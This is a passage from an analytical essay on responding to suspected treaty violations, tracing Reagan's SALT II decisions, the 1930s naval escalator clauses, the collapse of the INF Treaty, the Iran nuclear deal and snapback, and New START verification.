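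The missile was the SS-25, which carried one warhead on a mobile launcher. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance on the ten-warhead SS-24. A missile counted as new if its size, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight it can send towards a target) differed by more than 5% from that of an existing missile. Moscow answered that the SS-25 was only a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. American analysts thought the SS-25's throw-weight was far too high for it to count as a modernised SS-13.

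Soviet figures later supported the American position. For START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both arsenals, Moscow declared a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. The treaty had its own definition of throw-weight, but the SS-25's figure was two thirds higher, which is hard to reconcile with the Soviet explanation.

The United States was planning to do much the same thing. According to a 1985 options paper from the Office of the Historian, the country could not test or deploy both of its new missiles, the large MX and the small Midgetman, if it kept observing SALT II after the treaty expired. Reagan nevertheless described Midgetman as a fitting response to the SS-25.

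The dispute over telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, was more about the rule than the facts. Each side listened to these signals to estimate what the other's missiles could do. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan described Soviet encryption as almost total and found that it impeded verification. The Soviets asked the United States which measurements it needed. The United States refused to say because the answer would have revealed what its listening posts could use.

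Neither side clearly won this dispute. START I later replaced the disputed rule with a better one, which banned nearly all encryption of test data and required the parties to exchange recordings. The encryption had also made the SS-25's throw-weight harder to measure. A party that conceals evidence about a possible violation weakens its own defence, even if the concealment is legal.

The radar at Krasnoyarsk was the clearest case. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, so that they could not easily guide a defence of the interior. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar deep inside Siberia that faced across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. The Soviet Union said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The United States replied that its site, direction and capability suited early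 warning, and that it might be part of a nationwide missile defence.

In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Supreme Soviet that the radar violated the treaty, and Moscow dismantled it. His admission confirmed the American finding about the location but not the suspicion of a nationwide defence, which the Soviet Union never built.

American officials also accused the Soviet Union of having too many launchers and bombers in total. Because SALT II had never entered into force, they measured the excess against 2,504, the number Moscow had declared at the signing, rather than the treaty's ceiling of 2,250. In March 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who headed the American arms control agency, put the excess at about two Poseidon submarines' worth. Each Poseidon submarine carried 16 missiles, so the excess was about 32 launchers, or a little over 1%. Eight months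 later Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, described the Soviet total as "well above" 2,504. Neither man explained how large an excess should end the American pledge.

Wright and colleagues noted in April 1986 that the administration had reported an alleged violation involving a submarine missile to Congress but had not raised it with the Soviet Union, because it wanted to protect its sources. As a result, Moscow had no opportunity to correct or explain it.

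### A finding without an exit, June 1985

In 1985 the United States had to dismantle one Poseidon submarine to make room under the SALT limits for its seventh Trident. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* for 3 June record five options and no agreement. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said keeping or scrapping the older missiles would hardly affect the outcome of a war and the choice was largely political.

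Shultz wanted to keep the limits because the Soviet Union had missile production lines running and could expand faster. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger called SALT II "fatally flawed" and wanted the United States to stop regarding itself as bound when the treaty's term ended in December. William Casey, the CIA director, thought the Soviet Union already had all the weapons it needed, so the limits barely restrained it. Attorney General Edwin Meese argued that, since the treaties did not bind anyone, the issue was "how to get into the best propaganda position".

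Reagan asked how he should explain that the Soviet Union had dismantled 755 systems and the United States only 294. Vessey replied that the Soviet Union had removed much older missiles to make room for modern ones. Reagan wrote in his diary that day, "frankly I dont have the answer yet".

A week later, in *National Security Decision Directive 173*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan found that the Soviet Union was not exercising equal restraint. This released the United States from its 1982 promise, but he chose to "go the extra mile" and dismantle the submarine anyway. He would decide each later case by whether the Soviet Union corrected its violations, reversed its military build-up and negotiated seriously in Geneva.

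Only the first of these tests concerned compliance. SALT II permitted much of the build-up, and no agreement required progress in Geneva. Reagan had kept the promise in force after finding its condition unmet, and then widened the condition. A Soviet leader could reasonably wonder whether full compliance would keep the Americans within the limits.

The decision satisfied arms control groups and annoyed some of Reagan's officials. One complained that the policy meant "we're going to get tough--next time", according to *REAGAN*, a Los Angeles Times report from that week. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who usually favoured a hard line, called the decision "shrewd" and expected new evidence of cheating before the end of the year.

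### The advice before May 1986

The eighth Trident was due to begin sea trials in May 1986, which would put the United States over both the 656 and the 1,200 limits unless it dismantled two more Poseidon submarines. On 25 March, advisers discussed eight possible responses to the Soviet violations, as the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting* show. Weinberger favoured keeping the two submarines and replacing 50 single-warhead missiles with stored three-warhead ones, for a net gain of 100 warheads.

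John Whitehead, who spoke for the State Department, objected that the gain was small compared with the 7,000 warheads the United States already had, and that the Soviet Union had respected its numerical limits and would use an American breach as an excuse to ignore them. Adelman answered that arms control was like the tax code, in which no provision should be violated, and that the Soviet Union had exceeded the overall launcher ceiling for five years. Both were partly right. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, acknowledged in April that the Soviet Union was still dismantling MIRVed missiles to make room for new ones, but was over the overall launcher ceiling (Poindexter, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*).

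Treasury Secretary James Baker thought most of the options were symbolic and asked why the president needed symbolism now. Poindexter told him that the next Trident submarine would go to sea in May, which meant the American shipbuilding schedule had set the date.

Many of the hardliners were mainly concerned about credibility. Adelman warned that the worst outcome would be to publicise the violations and then do nothing. Casey made the same argument in the CIA's *DCI Talking Points* (1986), which he prepared for the meeting of 16 April. Iklé had described this problem 25 years earlier. But Crowe told the 16 April meeting that the proposed responses were "a wash" militarily. He wanted Reagan to protect the programme of new weapons, and warned against decisions that rested on "legalistic interpretations of the treaty".

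Wright and colleagues went further in the talking points they drafted for the same meeting. They compared the agreements to a contract that each party should follow only while doing so remained in its "net best interests". On that view, Soviet compliance was one consideration among several, and the 1982 promise had almost no force of its own.

Poindexter proposed a compromise that Reagan accepted. The United States would dismantle the two old submarines, which it had long planned to retire. In November it would fit a 131st bomber with cruise missiles, which would exceed the 1,320 limit, unless the Soviet Union met Reagan's tests first. Poindexter said that by then the situation would be "much better for us", because the United States would have stronger economic and military reasons to break the limit.

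Two of Vice President George Bush's advisers, Gregg and Watson, did not expect the delay to bring Moscow back into compliance, although it looked like a last chance to do so. In a passage that Bush underlined in *Memorandum From the Vice President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*, they told him that a Soviet return to compliance would be "very difficult, if not impossible", and that breaking the limit was therefore a "foregone conclusion".

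### From the announcement to the 131st bomber

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would in future base its forces on the Soviet threat rather than on the SALT limits. It would remain within SALT II for some months, and he would take any constructive Soviet steps into account. He promised not to deploy more launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, assuming no significant change in the threat.

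In *National Security Decision Directive 227*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan secretly told the Pentagon to preserve options for denying sensitive data to the Soviet Union, and to design them so that he could later decide to encrypt American telemetry. Poindexter had advised him to keep this out of the public record. Casey had warned in March that the United States would lose the moral initiative if it encrypted telemetry, since it was trying to stop the Soviet Union from doing the same.

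The announcement also ended American observance of the 1972 agreement, though hardly anyone had discussed that. Linhard and Kraemer admitted that day to "some confusion" about it. They considered keeping to the agreement because the Soviet violations of it were less significant, but recommended dropping it, partly because it let the Soviet Union keep more launchers. Reagan agreed. If the original promise had contained a separate condition for each agreement, he would have needed a separate finding to drop this one.

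The Standing Consultative Commission held a special session in July at Moscow's request. Poindexter reported to Reagan in August that the Soviet delegates had asserted full Soviet compliance, rejected Reagan's offer of a new framework and called his proposed ceilings unfair. The commission heard both sides but could not decide between them.

By 25 November the bomber was ready. The United States could still have stayed under the limit later by retiring two more Poseidon submarines, but Weinberger wanted to overhaul them. He told Reagan that they were a different type from the pair dismantled in the spring. According to the Office of the Historian, the note-taker added that Weinberger was wrong. Shultz, who had defended the limits in April, now agreed that SALT was behind them. He worried about how to explain why the United States had scrapped one pair of submarines and would keep the other,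 and Crowe replied that it wasn't easy to explain.

Reagan recorded his decision in his diary that evening: "to h—l with them we roll out the plane" (the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). The next day his staff advised him to present the deployment as the consequence of his May decision and to complete it before NATO ministers met in December. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that the bomber landed at an air base in Texas on 28 November, putting the United States over the 1,320 limit.

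### Which reasons were about Soviet conduct?

The reasons Reagan gave publicly in May included Soviet violations, complaints about the treaty, and American military needs. The last column shows an estimate of whether the Soviet Union could have removed each reason by November.

| Reason | What it concerned | Could Moscow have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| More SS-25s | Soviet compliance with SALT II | Hardly, since Reagan had called this violation irreversible |
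| Encrypted telemetry | Soviet compliance with SALT II | Yes, by sending readable signals |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty | Yes, by starting to dismantle it |
| Soviet build-up | Soviet forces, many of them within the SALT limits | Partly |
| Slow talks in Geneva | Negotiation | Only with offers that Washington liked |
| High limits, no cap on warheads, no ratification | The treaty's flaws | No |
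| Tight budgets and the value of each weapon | American programmes | No |

Nine months later, in the directive that described Soviet encryption, Reagan called Soviet non-compliance "the primary reason" for his decision. The violations were serious, and at least two of the three main findings were right. But he had made the same three findings in June 1985 and had kept to the limits. He already knew in 1982 that SALT II was unratified, and he thought it seriously flawed. The main change between the two decisions was in what the United States had to give up to comply. In 1985 and the spring of 1986, it could meet the limits by scrapping submarines near the end of their lives. By November, it would have had to give up weapons that its military wanted to keep. In the terms of the exit rule, the loss from ending the agreement had fallen, while the probability of a violation had hardly changed.

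The administration could fairly reply that Moscow had had almost a year and a half to stop encrypting its tests or to start taking down the radar, and had done neither. By warning, waiting and then acting, the administration behaved much as the model clause would require. The Soviet Union also went on deploying SS-25s, and Weinberger counted 70 by November. Still, Reagan had other complaints, and might have made the same decision even if the Soviet Union had reversed its violations. His advisers disagreed about what the Soviet Union would have to do.

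### What the condition achieved

The promise restrained the United States but required little sacrifice. Without it, Weinberger would have kept two old submarines that the navy instead dismantled. Reagan himself doubted their value, and asked in March 1986 why anyone would use something on its last legs.

It is harder to tell how far the promise restrained the Soviet Union. Moscow kept its MIRVed missiles just below the limits of 820 and 1,200, which suggests that the limits mattered to it. But it also added warheads, which SALT II did not cap directly. According to Reagan's statement, Soviet ballistic missiles carried about 7,000 warheads in 1979 and more than 9,000 in 1986. American estimates of what the limits prevented varied widely. In June 1985 the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, estimated that without the limits the Soviet Union could add 4,000 more warheads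 than the United States by 1990. Weinberger told Reagan that month that the Soviet Union could add 7,000 within the limits, while the Los Angeles Times reported a Pentagon figure of 2,000.

More people accepted the finding that the Soviet Union had violated its agreements than supported the decision to abandon the limits. By March 1986 Adelman thought most people accepted the finding, and the State Department also accepted it. Yet 53 senators asked Reagan in April to keep observing the limits, while 34 supported military responses to the violations. The House tried to impose the limits by law. When Reagan's decision to deploy the bomber became known in November, legislators were still arguing about how to respond and how much the limits were worth. Senator Albert Gore called the decision "an historic error", and Senator Dan Quayle called it "overdue" (the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides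 to Break SALT II Limit on Friday*).

Allies reacted similarly. According to Wright and colleagues, they sympathised with the need for some response but watched for signs that Washington was losing interest in arms control. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher praised the existing policy as "an important act of statesmanship" and advised Reagan to continue it. Weinberger claimed that Lord Carrington, NATO's secretary general, expected the United States to stop complying. Neither Thatcher nor Carrington appears to have disputed the violations.

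Soviet conduct changed little while the condition was in force. In April 1986 Reagan acknowledged modest improvement in some areas, such as the production rate of Backfire bombers (CIA's *National Security Decision Directive Consultation on U.S. Interim Restraint Policy* (1986)). He saw none on the SS-25, telemetry or the Krasnoyarsk radar. Moscow dismantled the radar only after Washington had made its removal a condition for further strategic arms treaties. That demand was narrower than "equal restraint" and tied to treaties that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, wanted. The political changes in Moscow probably mattered at least as much.

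The Soviet Union did not build without limits after the American breach, although critics of the decision had warned that a breach would free it to do so. In December 1986 the Soviet government condemned the breach but announced that it would keep to the SALT limits for the time being. A year later the two countries signed the INF Treaty. For START I, the Soviet Union declared 2,500 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as of September 1990, almost exactly the number it had declared in 1979.

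Moscow held back even after the United States had abandoned the limits, so its restraint does not show that the American condition had worked. Reagan had suggested an explanation in March 1986, when he told his advisers that the Soviet Union had more to gain economically from restraint. His critics may still have been right about the risk. They had warned that the Soviet Union had open production lines and could outbuild the United States in the short term, and nobody in November 1986 could be sure that Gorbachev would leave that capacity unused.

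## Choosing the response to a suspected violation

The table lists seven responses open to a promisor that suspects a violation, starting with the easiest to reverse. Reagan's advisers spent most of 1985 and 1986 arguing over only two options, staying under the SALT limits or exceeding them.

| Response | What it signals | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | The promisor has seen something and will listen to an innocent explanation | The counterpart learns what the promisor can see, and hides it better |
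| Joint commission | The doubt is serious enough for a formal record | Years of denial while the violation continues |
| Published finding | The promisor has made up its mind and stakes its reputation on it | The counterpart can no longer back down quietly |
| Time to cure | The promisor would rather keep the agreement than leave | A cheat uses the time to build |
| Proportionate relief | The promisor will not fall behind, but wants the limits to survive | Each side's mistakes can feed the other's |
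| Suspension | The limits no longer hold, but could return | Both sides build weapons that they will not want to scrap |
| Withdrawal | The promisor no longer expects the agreement to serve it | The violator goes free too, and any inspections end |

A counterpart can answer a private query by quietly correcting a mistake, but once the promisor has published its finding, the same correction looks like a confession. A government that publishes first therefore gives up the easiest remedy, as Washington did over a Soviet submarine missile in the 1980s.

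Going slowly also has a drawback, because a counterpart that is cheating gains from every month of talks. The promisor can limit this gain by setting a date for the next step when it takes the first one. It can also skip or shorten steps, as in the model clause, when a violation is large and growing quickly.

A cure period is useful only if the counterpart can do what the promisor asks within it. A state can turn off an encrypted transmitter in a day, but it cannot dismantle a large radar or destroy several battalions of missiles in two months. For slower work like this, the promisor should ask for a visible start by the deadline and set a later date for completion.

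Proportionate relief is rare in nuclear arms control, although Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets an injured party suspend a treaty in part. Drafters of naval treaties in the 1930s used proportionate relief much more.

### The naval escalator clause

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of that part, so Britain had a fixed limit while two nearby navies could build as many of these ships as they liked. Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause, let a party exceed its tonnage if new ships built by an outside power materially affected its security "in the opinion of that Party". It first had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which classes of ship and why. They could then make proportionate increases.

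The clause left the judgment to each party but quantified the response, and the rest of the treaty stayed in force. Using the clause also didn't require accusing anyone of a violation, because France and Italy had promised nothing about these ships.

Britain, France and the United States signed a successor, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, in 1936, after Japan had walked out of the negotiations. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons. Under Article 25, if an outside power built or authorised a ship above the limits, each party could exceed them as far as it considered necessary for its security. A party doing so had to state the size of the departure and its reasons, consult the others about keeping the departure small, and wait three months. Article 26 let a party depart from its announced building programme for the year if circumstances changed, but another party's permitted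 construction did not count as such a change. A similar rule would have stopped Reagan from adding permitted Soviet construction to his tests in 1985.

The parties used Article 25 in 1938. They had heard rumours that Japan was building battleships well above 35,000 tons, and in February they asked Tokyo for an assurance that it was not. Japan refused. The three governments gave notice at the end of March, and on 30 June they signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They had to negotiate the new figure because, according to the naval history website Navy General Board, the treaty contained no automatic increase in displacement.

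They acted because Japan refused to answer, without proof of what its shipyards were building. Their suspicion was correct, but their estimate was too low. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. Still, the clause let them respond without giving up the shared limit, which lasted until war broke out in September 1939.

The three navies had little to fear from one another, and the power they were responding to was outside the treaty. Matching is riskier between two rivals. Suppose two countries each deploy 1,550 warheads and each overestimates the other's force by 20. The promisor sees 1,570 and builds up to 1,570. The counterpart then sees 1,590 and matches it, and every further round adds another 20. If each side instead exceeds 1,550 by only half as much as it believes the other does, the increases shrink from round to round and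 both forces settle at 1,570.

Matching by half has a cost when the violation is real. If the counterpart has 100 warheads too many, the promisor stays 50 behind. For a small excess that is probably tolerable, and the model clause could include the rule after its paragraph on waiting periods:

> 5a. If the excess is 100 warheads or fewer, our country will suspend its promise only in part. It may add no more than half as many warheads as it finds the other party has over the limit.

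### The INF Treaty, 2013 to 2019

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, so neither side had a right to inspect when a dispute later arose over a new Russian cruise missile.

Washington started with some of the mildest responses available. It raised its concerns privately from 2013 and published a finding of violation in July 2014, without naming the missile. In late 2016 it called a meeting of the treaty's joint body, the Special Verification Commission. Both sides presented complaints there and made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. In late 2017 Washington revealed the missile's Russian name, 9M729. It also began research on its own ground-launched missile, which the treaty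 permitted as long as there were no flight tests.

By then the United States had privately given Russia the Russian designator for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that developed and made the missile, and the coordinates of the tests, according to the October 2018 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report. The United States had also explained that it did not mean either of two other Russian missiles with which Moscow might confuse this one.

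The public learned how the alleged violation worked only in November 2018, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The treaty allowed missiles intended for ships or aircraft to be tested to ranges over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Russia was also developing permitted cruise missiles at the same test site, and probably expected that work to provide cover for the 9M729 tests.

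Someone who saw only one of these tests could have thought it legal. The case for a violation depended on showing that both kinds of test used the same missile and that Russia meant to base it on land. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that this complexity partly explains why the Obama administration had not released conclusive evidence earlier. Even after the announcement, outsiders had little to examine. DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* notes that hardly any technical details were public.

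Russia had repeatedly denied any violation, and apparently did not publicly acknowledge the 9M729 missile until 26 November 2018, when Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had tested it but that it complied with the treaty. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that he accused Washington of inventing the charge to learn more about Russian missiles. That motive was conceivable, since knowledge of the other side's missiles had also been at stake in the telemetry dispute of the 1980s.

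On 4 December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia was violating the treaty, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, so the deadline was weak evidence that it wanted to stay. Sixty days was also little time for Russia to comply, because it had already fielded several battalions of the missile.

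Russia responded on 23 January 2019 by showing foreign military attachés and journalists a launcher and a missile container, and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The United States and several allies declined to attend. The display could not have settled much, because observers cannot tell how far a missile can fly by looking at its launcher and container.

Moscow also made three counter-charges, about armed drones, the target missiles that the United States used in missile-defence tests, and launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania that Moscow said could fire cruise missiles. The last was the most serious. Washington replied that the launchers lacked the equipment to do this. Yet in August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test made the Russian concern harder to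 dismiss, though it does not prove that the site in Romania broke the treaty.

In early February 2019 the United States suspended the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended it too, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The United States had used almost every step on the ladder of responses, but it spent five years on the lower steps and only eight months on the rest.

### Why allies accepted a finding they could not all check

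Most NATO members could not track a Russian cruise missile in flight, but some could check parts of the US account, and all could ask questions in private. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reports that Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, planned to brief allied defence and intelligence officials in Brussels before the ministers met. Similar limited disclosure might have helped the Reagan administration with its Yellow Rain allegations.

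The Obama administration's record probably helped more. The administration published the finding in 2014, although it wanted to keep the treaty and gained nothing obvious from the accusation. The Trump administration, which viewed arms control much less favourably, reached the same conclusion. Allies who suspected that Trump wanted an excuse to leave the treaty could see that the finding predated his presidency.

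Russia's conduct also counted against it. Russia acknowledged the missile only after its accuser had published the missile's name. That suggests guilt, though less strongly than it first seems, because an innocent state might also have kept a lawful weapon secret. But Russia also offered only a display of the missile when it could have offered an inspection with measurements.

The declaration of December 2018 is weak evidence of what the allies believed, because Trump had already decided to leave the treaty, and endorsing the finding kept NATO united and put the blame on Moscow. Their statement of July 2018 is better evidence, because Trump had not yet announced his decision. In it, NATO's leaders called a violation the most plausible assessment, given that Russia had provided no credible answer. They described the violation as probable and said what would change their minds, which few governments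 do.

Opinion was less settled outside the alliance. In December 2018 Russia asked the UN General Assembly to support preserving the treaty, and the Assembly voted 43 in favour and 46 against, with 78 abstentions. The vote was on Russia's text, not the 9M729, but so many abstentions suggest that the finding had persuaded few countries to take a side.

### The Iran deal and the American exit

In the INF case the promisor had a strong finding, but the United States had almost the opposite when it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Under that deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European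 Union. Erästö, in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, explains that the main limits were meant to block production of both highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the two routes to a bomb.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had inspectors in Iran and continuous monitoring at the main sites, judged Iran's conduct. It reported repeatedly that Iran was implementing its commitments. There were small lapses. In 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice rose slightly above 130 tonnes. The other participants treated this as a problem to fix, and Iran sent the surplus abroad.

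Paragraph 36 of the deal set out its own steps for responding to a suspected violation. A participant that believed another was not meeting its commitments could go to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve the matter. Foreign ministers then had 15 more, and a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in parallel with the ministers or in their place. After a final five days in the commission, the complaining participant could decide for itself whether the issue was "significant non-performance" and, if so, stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". The process could take as little as 35 days.

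Trump used none of this when he announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal and reimpose its sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. He also pointed to documents Israel had obtained on Iran's past weapons work. Some of these were reasonable objections to the deal, but none showed that Iran was exceeding its limits. The next day, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was implementing its commitments.

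Skipping the procedure hurt the United States later. In August 2020 it tried to restore UN sanctions under the deal's own rules, arguing that the Security Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the council's 15 members, including Britain and France, did not accept this, and the attempt failed.

### Iran's reductions

Paragraph 26 of the JCPOA records Iran's warning that if the United States or the European Union reimposed the sanctions the deal had lifted, Iran would see this as "grounds to cease performing its commitments", either wholly or partly. The trigger for this compliance condition is unusually clear because governments publish their sanctions, so no one needed secret intelligence to establish what the United States had done.

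Iran waited a year, then in May 2019 cited paragraphs 26 and 36 and announced that it would reduce its compliance in stages about 60 days apart.

| Date | Commitment that Iran stopped keeping |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Limits on stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67% |
| September 2019 | Limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground site at Fordow |
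| January 2020 | Limits on the number of centrifuges |

Iran kept admitting inspectors during these stages and said that it would reverse them if it received the promised economic benefits. In form, this was a careful use of proportionate relief, because Iran gave notice and reasons and at first exceeded the limits only slightly.

European governments did not accept that Iran was entitled to reduce its compliance with the nuclear deal. Paragraph 26 records that "Iran has stated" it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, but the other participants never wrote that they agreed. The European governments also denied Iran's claim that it had exhausted the dispute procedure. Even so, the deal's text supports Iran's first reductions quite well, because US sanctions had plainly returned, and Iran had named that event in advance.

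Iran's later responses to the American exit from the nuclear deal are harder to defend as proportionate. In April 2021, after an attack on its enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. This did not reduce the harm that sanctions caused Iran, and it gave Iranian engineers experience with advanced centrifuges that no later agreement could take back. The pressure fell partly on France, Germany and Britain, which had opposed the American exit but could not get their companies to defy American sanctions. A state that retaliates within a multiparty agreement can easily hurt the parties that still want to keep it.

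### How snapback gets around a veto

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can ordinarily veto new sanctions. The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal expected Russia or China to do this for Iran, so they arranged for a veto to restore sanctions instead of blocking them. *Resolution 2231 (2015)* allowed a participant in the deal to notify the council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the lifting of sanctions. If it did not adopt one, six earlier resolutions came back into force.

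Russia could still use its veto, but that would only have helped to bring back the sanctions. To keep them from returning, it needed the council to pass a resolution, with nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or the United States. No member could stop the process by refusing to propose a text, because the council's president had to propose one if nobody else did within ten days. Only the country that had complained could end the process, by reporting that the issue had been resolved.

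The Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American research institute, listed one permanent member's power to restore sanctions as an advantage of this design. It listed as a drawback Iran's threat to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned even in part. Snapback was also too large a response to a small violation, because it restored all six resolutions at once. The E3 opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but waited more than five years to trigger snapback.

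The E3 had to decide whether to use snapback before it expired with the resolution on 18 October 2025. Iran had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to negotiations. They notified the Security Council on 28 August. The E3 (2025) stated in the notification that they were "each acting individually", so that a complaint from any one of them would be enough.

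The council voted on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The text was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

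### Was it valid?

Iran, Russia and China dispute the validity of the E3's notification. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that it contravened the deal's dispute procedure. The deal and the Security Council resolution differ on this point. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, the complainant is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. The resolution only "encourages" participants to use it, and makes the vote depend on the notification alone. Britain told the council that the process required only a notification. Since the resolution brought the sanctions back, the E3 seem to have the stronger argument, although the deal's text gives their opponents some support.

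Russia also called the three governments "chronic violators" who had lost the right to complain. They had in fact kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift in October 2023, arguing that Iran had broken its commitments first. China argued that the American exit had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. France answered that, according to the IAEA, Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal.

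Neither side disputed that Iran was enriching uranium far above 3.67%, but they disagreed about whether paragraph 26 excused it. If it did, Iran had stopped performing without breaking the deal. The resolution doesn't require that question to be settled, because it requires only that a participant believe there is significant non-performance. A court applying good-faith review would almost certainly have accepted that the E3 believed this, since they had years of inspectors' reports to cite, and it could have done so without deciding who was to blame.

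More than a year later, the two groups of governments still disagree about whether the sanctions exist. In October 2026 Britain told the General Assembly that they "remain fully in force", and in November the Group of Seven industrial democracies reaffirmed that it would apply them, according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026). Russia and China maintain that the council's role ended on 18 October 2025.

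The reversed vote could restore the rules but not the people who monitor them, because the sanctions committee that snapback revived works by consensus and so needs Russia and China to agree. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings in its first nine months and could not agree on the eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel. It did let through 13 requests for exemptions from asset freezes, but each time Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee.

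*Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the expert panel, although 11 members had voted for it. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States now wants a monitoring group outside the council. A drafter who copies snapback should therefore make the sanctions committee and its experts return automatically along with the sanctions, or name a substitute in advance.

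Snapback has not brought Iran back to its limits either. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and a ceasefire in April did not lead to a nuclear agreement. According to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026), inspectors have been unable to verify the state of Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025. Their last figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%. Because of the war, it is impossible to say what the sanctions would have achieved alone.

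### A proven violation and a proven record of compliance

The United States left the INF Treaty after NATO accepted that Russia had broken it, and left the Iran nuclear deal even though inspectors found that Iran was complying. The exit rule helps explain why the decision was the same despite such different evidence. Trump thought he would gain by ending the Iran deal, and under the rule a promisor who expects to gain by ending a deal should leave whatever the probability of a violation, even if it is zero.

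In the INF case, the probability of a violation was already high in 2014, but the United States stayed in the treaty for almost five more years. By 2018 Russia had deployed the 9M729 missile in numbers, which made staying more disadvantageous. Trump also complained that the treaty restricted the United States while China, which had never joined, could build the same missiles. Russia could not have resolved that complaint even by destroying every 9M729. The American withdrawal then allowed Russia to openly deploy missiles it had denied having.

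The evidence made more difference to third parties. In 2018 the inspectors' reports gave Britain, France and Germany grounds to stay in the Iran deal without the United States, and two years later few governments would help Washington invoke the deal's rules. In 2019 US allies blamed Russia for the end of a treaty that the United States had chosen to leave. A promisor that cares what its allies do next therefore has a reason to want a finding they can believe. That reason was not enough to keep the United States in the Iran deal in May 2018, even though the three European governments had asked it to stay.

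## A pledge without inspections after New START

International inspectors gave other governments evidence about Iran's conduct, so those governments did not have to rely on Washington for it. Lavrov's pledge of February 2026, by contrast, depends on the size of US nuclear forces, which Russia can no longer check on site. The two countries have not inspected each other's nuclear bases since early 2020.

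### How the two sides used to count

To check New START's limits of 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, the United States and Russia exchanged full databases of their forces twice a year. Between exchanges, each side reported changes, such as a missile leaving a base for repair, usually within days. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier, so the other side could follow it from one report to the next. Inspectors could also make up to 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons.

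At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front section. Covers hid the warheads' design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

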